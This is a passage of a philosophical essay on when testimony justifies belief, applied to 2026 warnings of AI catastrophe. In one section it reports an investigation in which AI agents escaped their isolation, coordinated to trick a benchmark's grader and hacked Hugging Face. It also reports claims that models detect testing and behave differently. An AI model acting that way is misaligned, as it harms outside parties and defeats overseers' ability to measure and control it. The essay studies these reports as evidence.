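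Lackey can accept this correction without giving up any part of dualism. But how much credit the traveller deserves depends on which of his abilities matter. The experiments on lie detection suggest that he deserves little for judging that his informant looked honest, and more for asking a local person and for noticing when directions make no sense.

Pritchard (2008), in *A defence of quasi-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argues that two ideas about knowledge, that it is a kind of achievement and that it excludes luck, together support a new position, quasi-reductionism, which respects the motives of both reductionists and anti-reductionists. In the traveller's case, the first idea might require him to contribute something of his own, as reductionists insist. His contribution could be quite small, as anti-reductionists insist, provided that he is somewhere where informants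 are mostly honest and competent, so that he is not right by luck. Such an account needs no separate condition about the individual speaker, since Fred's luck is enough to explain why he does not know about the albatross. It is an account of knowledge and leaves open whether Fred is justified.

### Passing on knowledge

Faulkner combined demands on speaker and hearer several years before Lackey did. In *Testimonial Knowledge*, Faulkner (2000) argued that reductive and anti-reductive theories both fail to capture how an individual knower is related to the wider community of knowledge, and he proposed a hybrid. In his later review, he describes it as a condition on the audience combined with a claim about transmission. The condition, which Lackey also accepts, is that a hearer may accept testimony only if her other beliefs rationally support accepting it. The claim about transmission is that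 the resulting belief is knowledge because the testimony connects her with somebody who knows, not because of her reasons.

Lackey compares the view that testimony transmits knowledge to a line of people passing buckets, in which nobody can hand on water she doesn't have. She rejects this view and thinks people learn from one another's words rather than from one another's knowledge. Her conditions therefore require the statement to be reliable but place no requirement on the speaker's beliefs. She offers several counterexamples to transmission, and Faulkner responds to each.

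In one of Lackey's cases, Stella, a creationist teacher, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, but she has prepared the lesson carefully and her pupils seem to learn it from her. Faulkner replies that the pupils are relying on what biologists know, and that it is enough for someone further back in the chain to have the knowledge, even if the last speaker doesn't. This seems right, and it requires only a small change to the bucket picture.

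A stranger case is Bertha, who has a brain lesion that makes her consistently mistake each kind of animal for a particular other kind. After an operation, she also lies about what she thinks she has seen, always in a way that cancels the mistake. Her reports are therefore reliable, although she never believes them. Faulkner says that people could learn about animals from Bertha only by having evidence that she is accurate, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. This is knowledge by induction, so it doesn't count against a theory of what is special about testimony.

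The case of Persia, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder for him. Her eye doctor warns her that the drops he has given her will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time he is wrong. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells a friend. The warning defeats her justification, so she doesn't know that there was a badger, and nobody earlier in the chain does either. Yet her friend, who knows she is reliable and hasn't heard about the drops, seems to learn from her that there was one.

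Faulkner replies to a similar case that either the speaker really knows, or the hearer is again treating the speaker as a thermometer. But a defender of transmission can say this about any counterexample. If knowledge from a speaker's words counts as testimonial only when somebody has passed it on, no example could show that testimony does more than pass knowledge on. The friend is doing what hearers ordinarily do, so it is odd to say that she has not learned about the badger from testimony.

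Some philosophers think that testimony also passes on the speaker's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to this in which two detectives investigate a theft of curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells the owner only that there was exactly one thief. The owner is clearly justified in believing this. If she had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and would not support the conclusion that there was one thief. Her justification seems to come from two competent people telling her the same thing.

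### Audi on knowledge without justification

Robert Audi's mixed view treats knowledge and justification differently. Fricker's *Audi on Testimony* (2007) examines two of his theses about knowledge. The first is that a hearer gains knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has it. The second is that the hearer does gain it if the speaker has it and the hearer has no defeater. This account is anti-reductionist because it doesn't require positive reasons. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Audi is not an anti-reductionist about justification, which he thinks needs support from the hearer's other beliefs.

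Audi can separate knowledge from justification because he thinks that justification depends at least partly on things a person could become aware of by reflection, while knowledge need not. His example is a prodigy who reliably gives the answers to complicated sums without any awareness of working them out. Audi would say that the prodigy knows the answers but has no justification for believing them.

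This view plausibly implies that Fred is justified in believing Pauline, because he has good reasons to trust her, but doesn't know what she tells him about albatrosses, because she doesn't know it herself. It also implies that the three-year-old can know that the stove is hot because her father, who tells her so, knows it, even if she is too young to have any justification.

Audi's theses work less well for Sam. The alien presumably knows about the tigers, so if Sam has no defeater, he knows about them too, although he isn't justified in believing it. Audi could borrow Perrine's argument that Sam does have a defeater. Stella's pupils are also a problem, because she doesn't know what she is teaching them. Audi would need to let the knowledge lie further back in the chain, as Faulkner does. More generally, most philosophers think that knowledge involves justification, and they will find it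 strange that a child can know that the stove is hot without being justified in believing it.

### What each view asks of the speaker and the hearer

A hearer deciding whether to believe someone can act only on what she can find out. Lackey, Faulkner and Audi all set conditions on the speaker that a hearer may be unable to check. Those conditions help determine whether she gains justification or knowledge, but they can't guide her decision.

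| View | Asked of the speaker | Asked of the hearer |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Nothing | Reasons, not taken from testimony, to think that testimony in general is reliable; no undefeated defeater |
| Fricker's local reductionism | Nothing, for the hearer to be justified | An assessment of this speaker's sincerity and competence on this occasion; no undefeated defeater (small children need only the latter) |
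| Burge's default entitlement | An intelligible statement, presented as true | No stronger reason not to believe it |
| Default entitlement with monitoring (Goldberg and Henderson) | As for Burge | No undefeated defeater, and alertness to any that might arise |
| Lackey's dualism | A reliable statement | Reasons that make belief at least not irrational; no undefeated defeater; proper functioning as a recipient |
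| Faulkner's hybrid, for knowledge | Knowledge, in the speaker or further back in the chain | Other beliefs that rationally support accepting the statement |
| Pritchard's quasi-reductionism, for knowledge | No separate condition, but the hearer must not be right by luck | Abilities that earn a significant share of the credit |
| Audi, for knowledge | Knowledge | No defeater |
| Audi, for justification | Nothing | Support from other beliefs, which the hearer need not reason from |

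## May warnings of AI catastrophe be accepted by default?

Hardly anyone can work out alone whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People who expect one are mostly relying on somebody's word, and so are people who feel sure that there won't be one. The warnings also mix claims of very different kinds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had trained models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in public. His remarks, which IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects, include four kinds of claim:

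- An incident happened. OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had hacked into another company's systems of their own accord.
- Current models can do some things and not others. At worst they might hack into infrastructure, and they aren't intelligent enough to cause human extinction.
- Some people hold a certain opinion of the danger. The people who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over.
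- A catastrophe is likely. The world is heading for scenarios in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

A hearer might reasonably take Coxon's word for one of these and not for another.

### Reports of an incident

The hacking is unusually well documented. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to trick the program that marked the test. About 700 of them then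 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the marking worked.

Hume would ask how many witnesses there are, what they stand to gain and whether they agree. OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is embarrassing for OpenAI. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. It is hard to see why all three would agree on an attack that never took place. A hearer who needs only the absence of doubt may believe the report, and so may one who needs Lackey's minimal reasons and a reliable speaker. Fricker also requires the hearer to know that the investigators were in a position to find out, and METR describes in detail what access they had.

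Some of the details are less secure. METR worked almost entirely from records that OpenAI supplied, so the two are often not independent sources. METR could test some of this material. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. On other points METR had only OpenAI's word, for instance that METR was missing no critical step in the incident between 26 June and 6 July.

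METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that its wish not to discourage future invitations influenced some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access American air-crash investigators get. But all these pressures would tend to make METR kinder to OpenAI, so they are a reason to scrutinize claims that reflect well on the company and hardly any reason to doubt that 700 agents joined the attack.

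The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the analysis agents missed a large amount of data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The account of the attackers' motives probably depends more on the AI summaries than the count of attackers does, so it deserves less confidence.

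A reader who trusts METR by default should also believe what METR writes about its own limitations, and so should hold some of its findings only tentatively. A reader who follows Fricker's view should do much the same here.

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators also called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. The investigator presents these as personal opinions, separate from the joint findings. A reader may be justified in believing every finding without being justified in believing that the attack was a warning of something worse, because that is a claim about the future.

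### Claims about what models can do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. The public could not try the model, and a company that sells AI gains from making its products look powerful. That motive is a reason for doubt on any of the theories. But the makers of the software can check whether a flaw exists, so a false claim would be easy to expose, and a hearer who knows this has a good positive reason to believe the announcement. The July attack supports the wider claim that some models can break into real companies. However, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so the attack doesn't show what an ordinary customer could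 get a model to do.

It takes more evidence to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can, because a single success proves an ability, whereas a failure may mean only that nobody tried the right method. OpenAI, for example, didn't expect its isolated agents to find one another. Coxon's assurance that current models couldn't cause extinction needs this stronger evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agrees with him. Both men work closely with the models and neither is trying to play down the danger, so their reassurance is more credible than a salesman's would be.

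Coxon has also claimed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, that today's models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. If that's true, tests may not reveal everything a model can do, which partly undercuts his reassurance about the models' limits. That reassurance also applies only to the models he knew in September 2026, so a hearer who repeats it a year later is relying on him about models he may never have seen.

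### A speaker's estimate and the hearer's own

Hubinger replied to Coxon in public that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. His own opinion is a basic fact about himself, and Fricker lets hearers assume that a stranger is competent and sincere on such matters. Hume, Lackey and defenders of a default right would also let a hearer believe him about this. So a hearer may be justified in believing that Hubinger's estimate is above 10%.

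To conclude that the chance is actually above 10%, she also has to assume that his estimates of this kind of danger are about right. His knowledge of his own mind doesn't make that likely. A bettor can know exactly how confident he is that his horse will win and still be consistently overconfident.

Believing that an expert holds an estimate is different from sharing it, as disagreement among experts shows. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%. A hearer can believe that one expert's estimate is 10% and another's is 95%, and both beliefs may be true, but she can't adopt both figures as her own. If taking speakers' word for their estimates also justified her in sharing them, she would be justified in holding two incompatible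 estimates at once.

One objection to this is that someone who says "I think the shop is shut" is normally telling the hearer about the shop, not about himself, and Hubinger was presumably trying to tell people about AI. If so, he has made a forecast, and the hearer has to judge it as one. Also, on Fricker's later view, hearers should believe a speaker only if the best explanation of his words is that he knows. Hubinger's "I personally think" counts against believing him on this view, because someone who gives a personal estimate is signalling that he doesn't know.

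Hubinger's estimate is still evidence. Suppose researchers like him would give a figure this high twice as often if the danger were real as if it weren't. By the odds formula, a hearer who started at 2% should then move to about 4%, well below the 10% he gave. How far she should move depends on how well such estimates track the danger, which she can't infer from his sincerity.

Coxon also reported what other people think. He is a good witness to what his colleagues said, such as the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", which he says he heard inside Anthropic. His report is weaker evidence of a general opinion among "the people building AI", since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and says himself that many at OpenAI haven't taken the stakes to heart. Hubinger's public agreement supports the report, at least for Anthropic. But "it could kill us all" is true even if the chance is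 1%, so a hearer can accept everything Coxon reports about his colleagues without believing that a catastrophe is likely.

The same care is needed with the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed by 28 July 2026. The signatories write of "a real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for managing the pace of AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't mention extinction. The blogger thezvi approves of this wording because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger, but he tells his readers to conclude from the letter that many of the signatories are "terrified". Some may be, but we can't tell how many from the letter, because people who weren't terrified could sign it too.

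### The forecast that a catastrophe is likely

On Hume's view, a hearer may trust a forecaster whose similar forecasts have come true. Machines cleverer than people have never taken over, so there are no past cases to check. This does not make the forecast incredible, since Hume thought testimony could have convinced even the Indian prince of frost. But the people who could have told the prince about ice had seen it, while those who warn of the catastrophe Coxon fears can only have reasoned about it.

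Most of the arguments for a default right also give little support here. Reid's instinct of veracity makes speakers honest but doesn't make them good at prediction. Coady's argument from language covers little beyond what people can see and name together. Graham's argument is weak on subjects that had little bearing on our ancestors' survival, such as distant technology. Only Burge's argument covers forecasts as fully as everyday remarks, because it applies to any intelligible statement presented as true. A default right to believe that a catastrophe is likely therefore depends on Burge's argument, the most disputed of the four.

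Fricker does not let hearers assume by default that a speaker is competent on subjects people often get wrong. She adds that even a generally trustworthy person may be unreliable on something "notoriously tricky". A hearer must therefore know something specific about the forecaster's abilities. Coxon's three years of research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, qualify him to say how fast models have improved. But whether models will kill people also depends on what safety researchers discover, what governments do and whether rival companies can cooperate, and his research doesn't make him an expert on all of that.

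A hearer can still learn a good deal from the reasons behind a warning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he fears that the pressure to win will force companies to cut corners later. She can assess this argument using what she knows about competition in other industries. Hubinger supplies one of its premises when he writes that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has such a plan, and his employer gains nothing from the admission. A hearer who finds the argument convincing relies on testimony for facts about the present and on her own reasoning for the conclusion, which gives her a much better basis for believing it than Coxon's word alone.

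Lackey's conditions give a less definite answer. Most hearers have some positive reason to believe a researcher, who knows more about AI than they do. If that reason meets the minimum she requires, whether their belief is justified depends on whether the researcher's forecast is reliable, which nobody can yet find out. Two people who believed opposite forecasts could not tell which of them was justified.

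### When speakers contradict one another

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea for years. His reassurance is also testimony, so if a hearer may believe Hinton by default, she may believe LeCun by default too. But she can't believe both, and each man's testimony gives her a rebutting defeater for the other's.

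A defender of the default view can accept this, because the right to believe testimony is defeasible and the disagreement defeats it. A hearer who has heard both men should suspend judgement unless she finds a reason to prefer one. But such a reason, for example one speaker's better record on similar questions, is what reductionists call a positive reason. So once speakers disagree publicly, the default view and the positive-reasons requirement have almost the same consequences.

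A teenager who has seen Coxon's posts warning of AI catastrophe and nothing else on the subject has no actual defeater, so on the plain default principle she is justified in believing him. She probably has a normative defeater, though, since one search would show that prominent researchers disagree. Someone who has heard only reassurance could find the warnings just as easily.

The modest version of the default view handles disagreement best, because it still counts what each side says as some evidence. If the two sides' testimony counts equally, it cancels out and the hearer is back where she started; otherwise she leans one way without being entitled to be sure. She also needn't suspend judgement about everything. Coxon and Hubinger disagree with LeCun about the future, but nobody in this dispute thinks that the models of 2026 could cause human extinction, so she may still accept by default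 that they could not.

### Money, reputation and personal cost

Speakers who gain from being believed may be insincere, and people can gain either by warning about AI or by dismissing the warnings. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to hopes for AI, so many people stand to lose if the public becomes frightened. LeCun, who left Meta and founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, may benefit if people think today's language models are a dead end. An executive who warns that his product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Nearly every informed speaker has some stake, so a hearer who ignored all interested parties would have almost no informed testimony to rely on.

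Asking why a speaker said something, as Fricker does, is more useful than a rule against believing interested speakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He may be sincere, but his position requires little sacrifice from OpenAI, because the letter asks for arrangements that would bind its rivals too, and its signatories say that no company is in a position to slow down alone. A warning is weak evidence of the speaker's belief if giving it would be just as convenient for someone who didn't believe it.

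Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and he left after four. He says he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The sacrifice was real but partial, because he still holds OpenAI stock from his previous job, according to NDTV. His post also drew more than 100 million views, and some people would value that attention highly.

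Suppose a researcher predicts a catastrophe, and a hearer thinks he is either sincere and right, sincere but mistaken, or lying (leaving aside liars who happen to be right). She then learns that he gave up his shares, which she thinks a sincere person is six times as likely to do as an insincere one. This is evidence that he is sincere, but even a total sacrifice would not be evidence that he is competent.

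| Possibility | Before she learns of the sacrifice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| He is insincere | 40% | 10% |
| He is sincere but mistaken | 40% | 60% |
| He is sincere and right | 20% | 30% |

The prediction becomes more credible only because the hearer can nearly rule out a lie. Someone who is wrong about the end of the world has the same motive to give up his shares as someone who is right, so sincere speakers who are wrong still outnumber those who are right by two to one. People have given away their farms because they expected the world to end on a particular day. Even if the hearer became certain that the speaker was sincere, her confidence in the prediction could not rise above one third.

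Anti-reductionists can reasonably reply that having a stake does not prove that a speaker is lying. If a stake always cancelled the right to believe, nobody could take a plumber's word that a pipe is leaking. On Fricker's own distinction, a stake merely raises a question about trustworthiness, and it takes strong evidence of untrustworthiness to cancel a meaningful presumptive right. But a customer can check the pipe, and a plumber who invents leaks will lose customers. A forecaster who is wrong about the next decade faces no penalty until the decade is over, and if he correctly predicts extinction, nobody will be left to credit him. A stake should therefore count for more when a false claim would take longer to expose.

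### How many witnesses signed the letter?

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The 1,134 signatures can't be independent pieces of evidence. If they were, and each multiplied the odds of the danger by only 1.05, together they would multiply the odds by about 10<sup>24</sup>. A hearer who had thought the danger almost impossible would then become nearly certain of it, and nobody should be convinced that easily.

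The signatories' warnings are not independent of one another. All the signatories endorsed one text, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative (Allwork.Space, *More than 1,100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort*, 2026). They work together, read the same essays and hear the same incidents discussed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so employees there could sign without defying their employers. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July, 267 of the signatories were anonymous, so a reader can't check what they work on (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

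Nor are they a fair sample. The letter's supporters at three companies, set against the number of people each employs according to LinkedIn, were:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Andrew Trask made this count, which thezvi quotes. Almost half of the signatures come from Anthropic, which presents itself as especially concerned with safety and so probably attracts people who are already worried. However, the other 96% of employees haven't testified against the letter by not signing it. Many do unrelated jobs, may never have seen it, or may agree with it but dislike petitions.

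Anti-reductionists can answer that dependence is normal among experts. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and patients are still right to believe them when they agree. Dependence reduces the number of separate witnesses without making any of them less reliable, so if a hearer has a default right to believe one researcher, she doesn't lose it when a thousand colleagues who share his sources agree with him. This seems correct as far as it goes, but doctors' agreement is impressive because their textbooks change depending on whether patients recover. If a community has no such results to learn from, its members can go on confirming one another's opinion whether or not it is true.

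The letter is still good evidence that many people who build AI think governments should prepare to control its pace. They are the best authorities on their own opinions, and those opinions are most of what they asserted.

### Whether higher stakes require more reasons

Fricker remarks at the end of *Against Gullibility* that a fuller theory would take account of the consequences of error. She observes that people are less ready to believe something without checking the speaker's credentials when it matters very much whether it is true. Freedman's *Testimony and Epistemic Risk* (2015) builds a theory of justification around this idea. Freedman holds that a person is justified in believing something only if their evidence for it is in proportion to their interest in it, where an interest is anything they care about for practical or emotional reasons.

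In her main example, Freedman and a companion hear a news report that British Airways pilots are on strike. The companion has no travel plans, while Freedman has a ticket to London for her best friend's wedding the following weekend. They have the same evidence, but Freedman concludes that only the companion is justified in believing the report, and that she herself should suspend judgement. She calls the danger of believing something false "epistemic risk", and thinks more risk requires more evidence. When little is at stake, a speaker's bare word is a weak reason but a sufficient one. She thinks this explains why the default view looks right about trivial matters, and she sides with reductionists because even there the hearer has a reason.

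Freedman says that the evidence a person needs depends on how bad it would be for her to believe the claim if it were false. Everybody has an interest in whether AI will kill them, so on this view neither a bare warning nor a bare reassurance would be enough for most people. Someone who wrongly believes the warning may abandon her studies or live in dread, while someone who wrongly believes the reassurance may vote against measures that would have saved her life. The reassurance therefore probably needs more support.

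The theory also implies, oddly, that a man who doesn't care whether humanity survives would be justified in expecting a catastrophe from a single headline, while a mother who cares a great deal would not be justified by the same headline. Freedman accepts this sort of asymmetry, but here it suggests that indifference helps people find out the truth. A defender of the default view might say instead that both have equally good evidence, and that the mother has more reason to look for further evidence.

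Freedman counts the harm of believing a false warning but leaves out the harm of failing to believe a true one. Including that harm can reverse the argument's conclusion. Suppose that believing a true warning gains 1 point, believing a false one loses 4, and failing to believe a true one loses *m*. Then believing is the better policy when the probability that the warning is true exceeds 4/(5 + *m*). This threshold is 80% if failing to believe a true warning loses nothing, and 20% if it loses 15 points.

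But it would be absurd for a hearer to believe that a catastrophe is coming while thinking it 80% likely that none is. Here the calculation describes when to act as if something were true, rather than when to believe it. Stakes clearly matter to action. Whether they also matter to belief is disputed, but this makes little difference to someone deciding what to do about a warning, because she can act without settling what to believe.

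### Taking precautions without believing the warning

Freedman's traveller should suspend judgement about the strike, but she would be foolish not to ring the airline before the weekend. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. Similarly, a hearer who isn't justified in believing that AI will cause a catastrophe may be justified in supporting measures against one.

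*Pacing the Frontier* asks for a measure of this kind. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, signed it while saying that he doesn't know whether or when it may be necessary to slow AI development. He thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. A reader can agree with him without deciding between Hinton and LeCun, as long as she thinks the danger is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

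How likely that is depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would remove a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000 units. On average it saves 200 units multiplied by the probability of the loss, so it is worth taking if that probability is above 0.5%. The hearer who moved from 2% to 4% after reading Hubinger's reply should already have supported such a precaution at 2%.

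This reasoning has a weakness, because anybody can make a precaution look worthwhile by describing a large enough loss. If a stranger says that the sun will explode unless his hearers send him £10, they can ignore him because his word barely raises the probability of an explosion, and because they could tell an equally good story in which paying him causes one. Testimony about AI therefore has to make the danger appreciably more probable than an invented one, even for a hearer who only wants to take precautions. Hume's question about whether people say such things when they are false still applies, though the hearer can accept a much less complete answer than she would need for belief.

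Expensive precautions also have dangers. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. This is also a forecast, and the people making it have an interest in continuing the work. A hearer who accepts it by default but demands evidence from Coxon applies a double standard. Preparing the tools for a joint slowdown would do little harm under either forecast, so she can support it with only a rough idea of the probabilities. Before she supports stopping the work, she needs to know how much weight each side's estimates deserve.

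## What the track records of speakers on AI risk show

A hearer who wants to know how much weight each side's estimates deserve can look into the people who made them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can do this when two experts contradict each other and she can't judge the subject for herself. (It was he who made the case of Henry and the barns well known.) He listed five kinds of evidence that she might use:

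1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Most of this evidence is of little help on AI risk. Credentials favour neither side, since Turing Award winners disagree. Most informed speakers have some interest in being believed, and people who work together and read the same essays are not independent witnesses. Goldman shows that if one expert is as likely to agree with another when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement adds no evidence, even if he agrees with her only 40% of the time.

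Arguments look more promising, because Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate she can't follow. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers the rebuttals, the first probably knows more. But a quick, smooth manner, which lawyers coach witnesses to adopt, can give the same impression, and both sides of the AI dispute have had years to prepare their answers.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to believe. Someone who can't judge an expert's present answers would seem unable to judge the past ones either, but Goldman replies that a question can be beyond a novice at one time and easy for her at another. Almost nobody in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer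 that he has some way of knowing, without learning what it is. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Once she has identified a few experts, she can also give some credit to the people they have trained or recommended.

Goldman admits that a novice can seldom do this in practice. A juror, for example, can't research the past testimony of the experts in front of him. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, and doubts that novices who try to choose between experts reliably end up with better justified judgements. Fricker would add that an explanation of why someone made a claim can count for more than his record. But several people and groups with opinions about AI risk have made forecasts that anyone can now check, so a hearer can at least try to assess their track records.

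### Yudkowsky's past forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom he did most to develop and spread the worry that AI will kill everyone. By 2022 he was writing as if this were almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about it for a long time. His evidence was a list of past forecasts. Two of them plainly failed:

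- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. He was virtually certain that someone would misuse it.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human beings, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel calls his other examples more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power using some deep insight to write a program that rapidly improves itself. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected (though Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end). Garfinkel also thinks that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the danger at around 50% based on arguments with large gaps. In his view, Yudkowsky later relied too heavily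 on theorems about rational choice that are of little use in predicting how AI systems will behave.

The last two charges are not really about a track record. A hearer has to assess the arguments to agree that they had gaps, and Goldman's novice can't do that. She can check the first two examples by comparing dates.

Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and said that a fuller survey would make a better impression. He also put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at about 50%. The list shows that Yudkowsky has made confident mistakes about technology, and how he made them. Because the examples were selected, it can't show how often he made such mistakes, which matters because five bad forecasts would be damning out of ten but impressive out of a hundred.

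Another researcher replied that anybody who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Most people without comparable errors have never made a large claim, so comparing errors rewards those who keep quiet. This researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and still giving his general outlook a good deal of weight. The researcher gave the example of a claim that Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and other researchers think is 10% likely. Halving his figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is twice the probability the hearer would have reached by ignoring him.

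Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight. Another comment in the thread shows why the probabilities matter. If doom from AI is 99.99% certain, work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity makes a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance of doom is 50%, that work makes a difference in half of all futures, so it is 5,000 times as valuable.

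Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him but a poor reason to adopt his probability estimates. A hearer trying to decide how likely a catastrophe is should give his near-certainty less weight because he has overestimated danger twice before. But those early errors don't show that the danger is small. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

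### The tournament of 2022

Comparing track records is fairer when everyone has answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either "superforecasters" or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. Superforecasters are people with proven records of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a couple of years. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

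Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
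| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The superforecasters are the ones with track records, but they earned them on short-range questions, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or unprecedented events. The experts' forecasts are also open to doubt, because people already worried about AI may have been more likely to become experts on its risks and to join the tournament. A reader of the announcement quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of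 effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger.

The organisers used reciprocal scoring to score long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. In this method, each participant also predicts what other participants will say, and earns more for predicting it well. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, partly because the second group contained only five people. The superforecasters are also a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasts together. They did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another's answers, which is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

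*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. That may be part of the explanation, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it far surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts for the next two years. The sceptics' forecasts for 2100 were also just as unlikely to embarrass them, so the same bias could have affected them.

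### What came true by 2025

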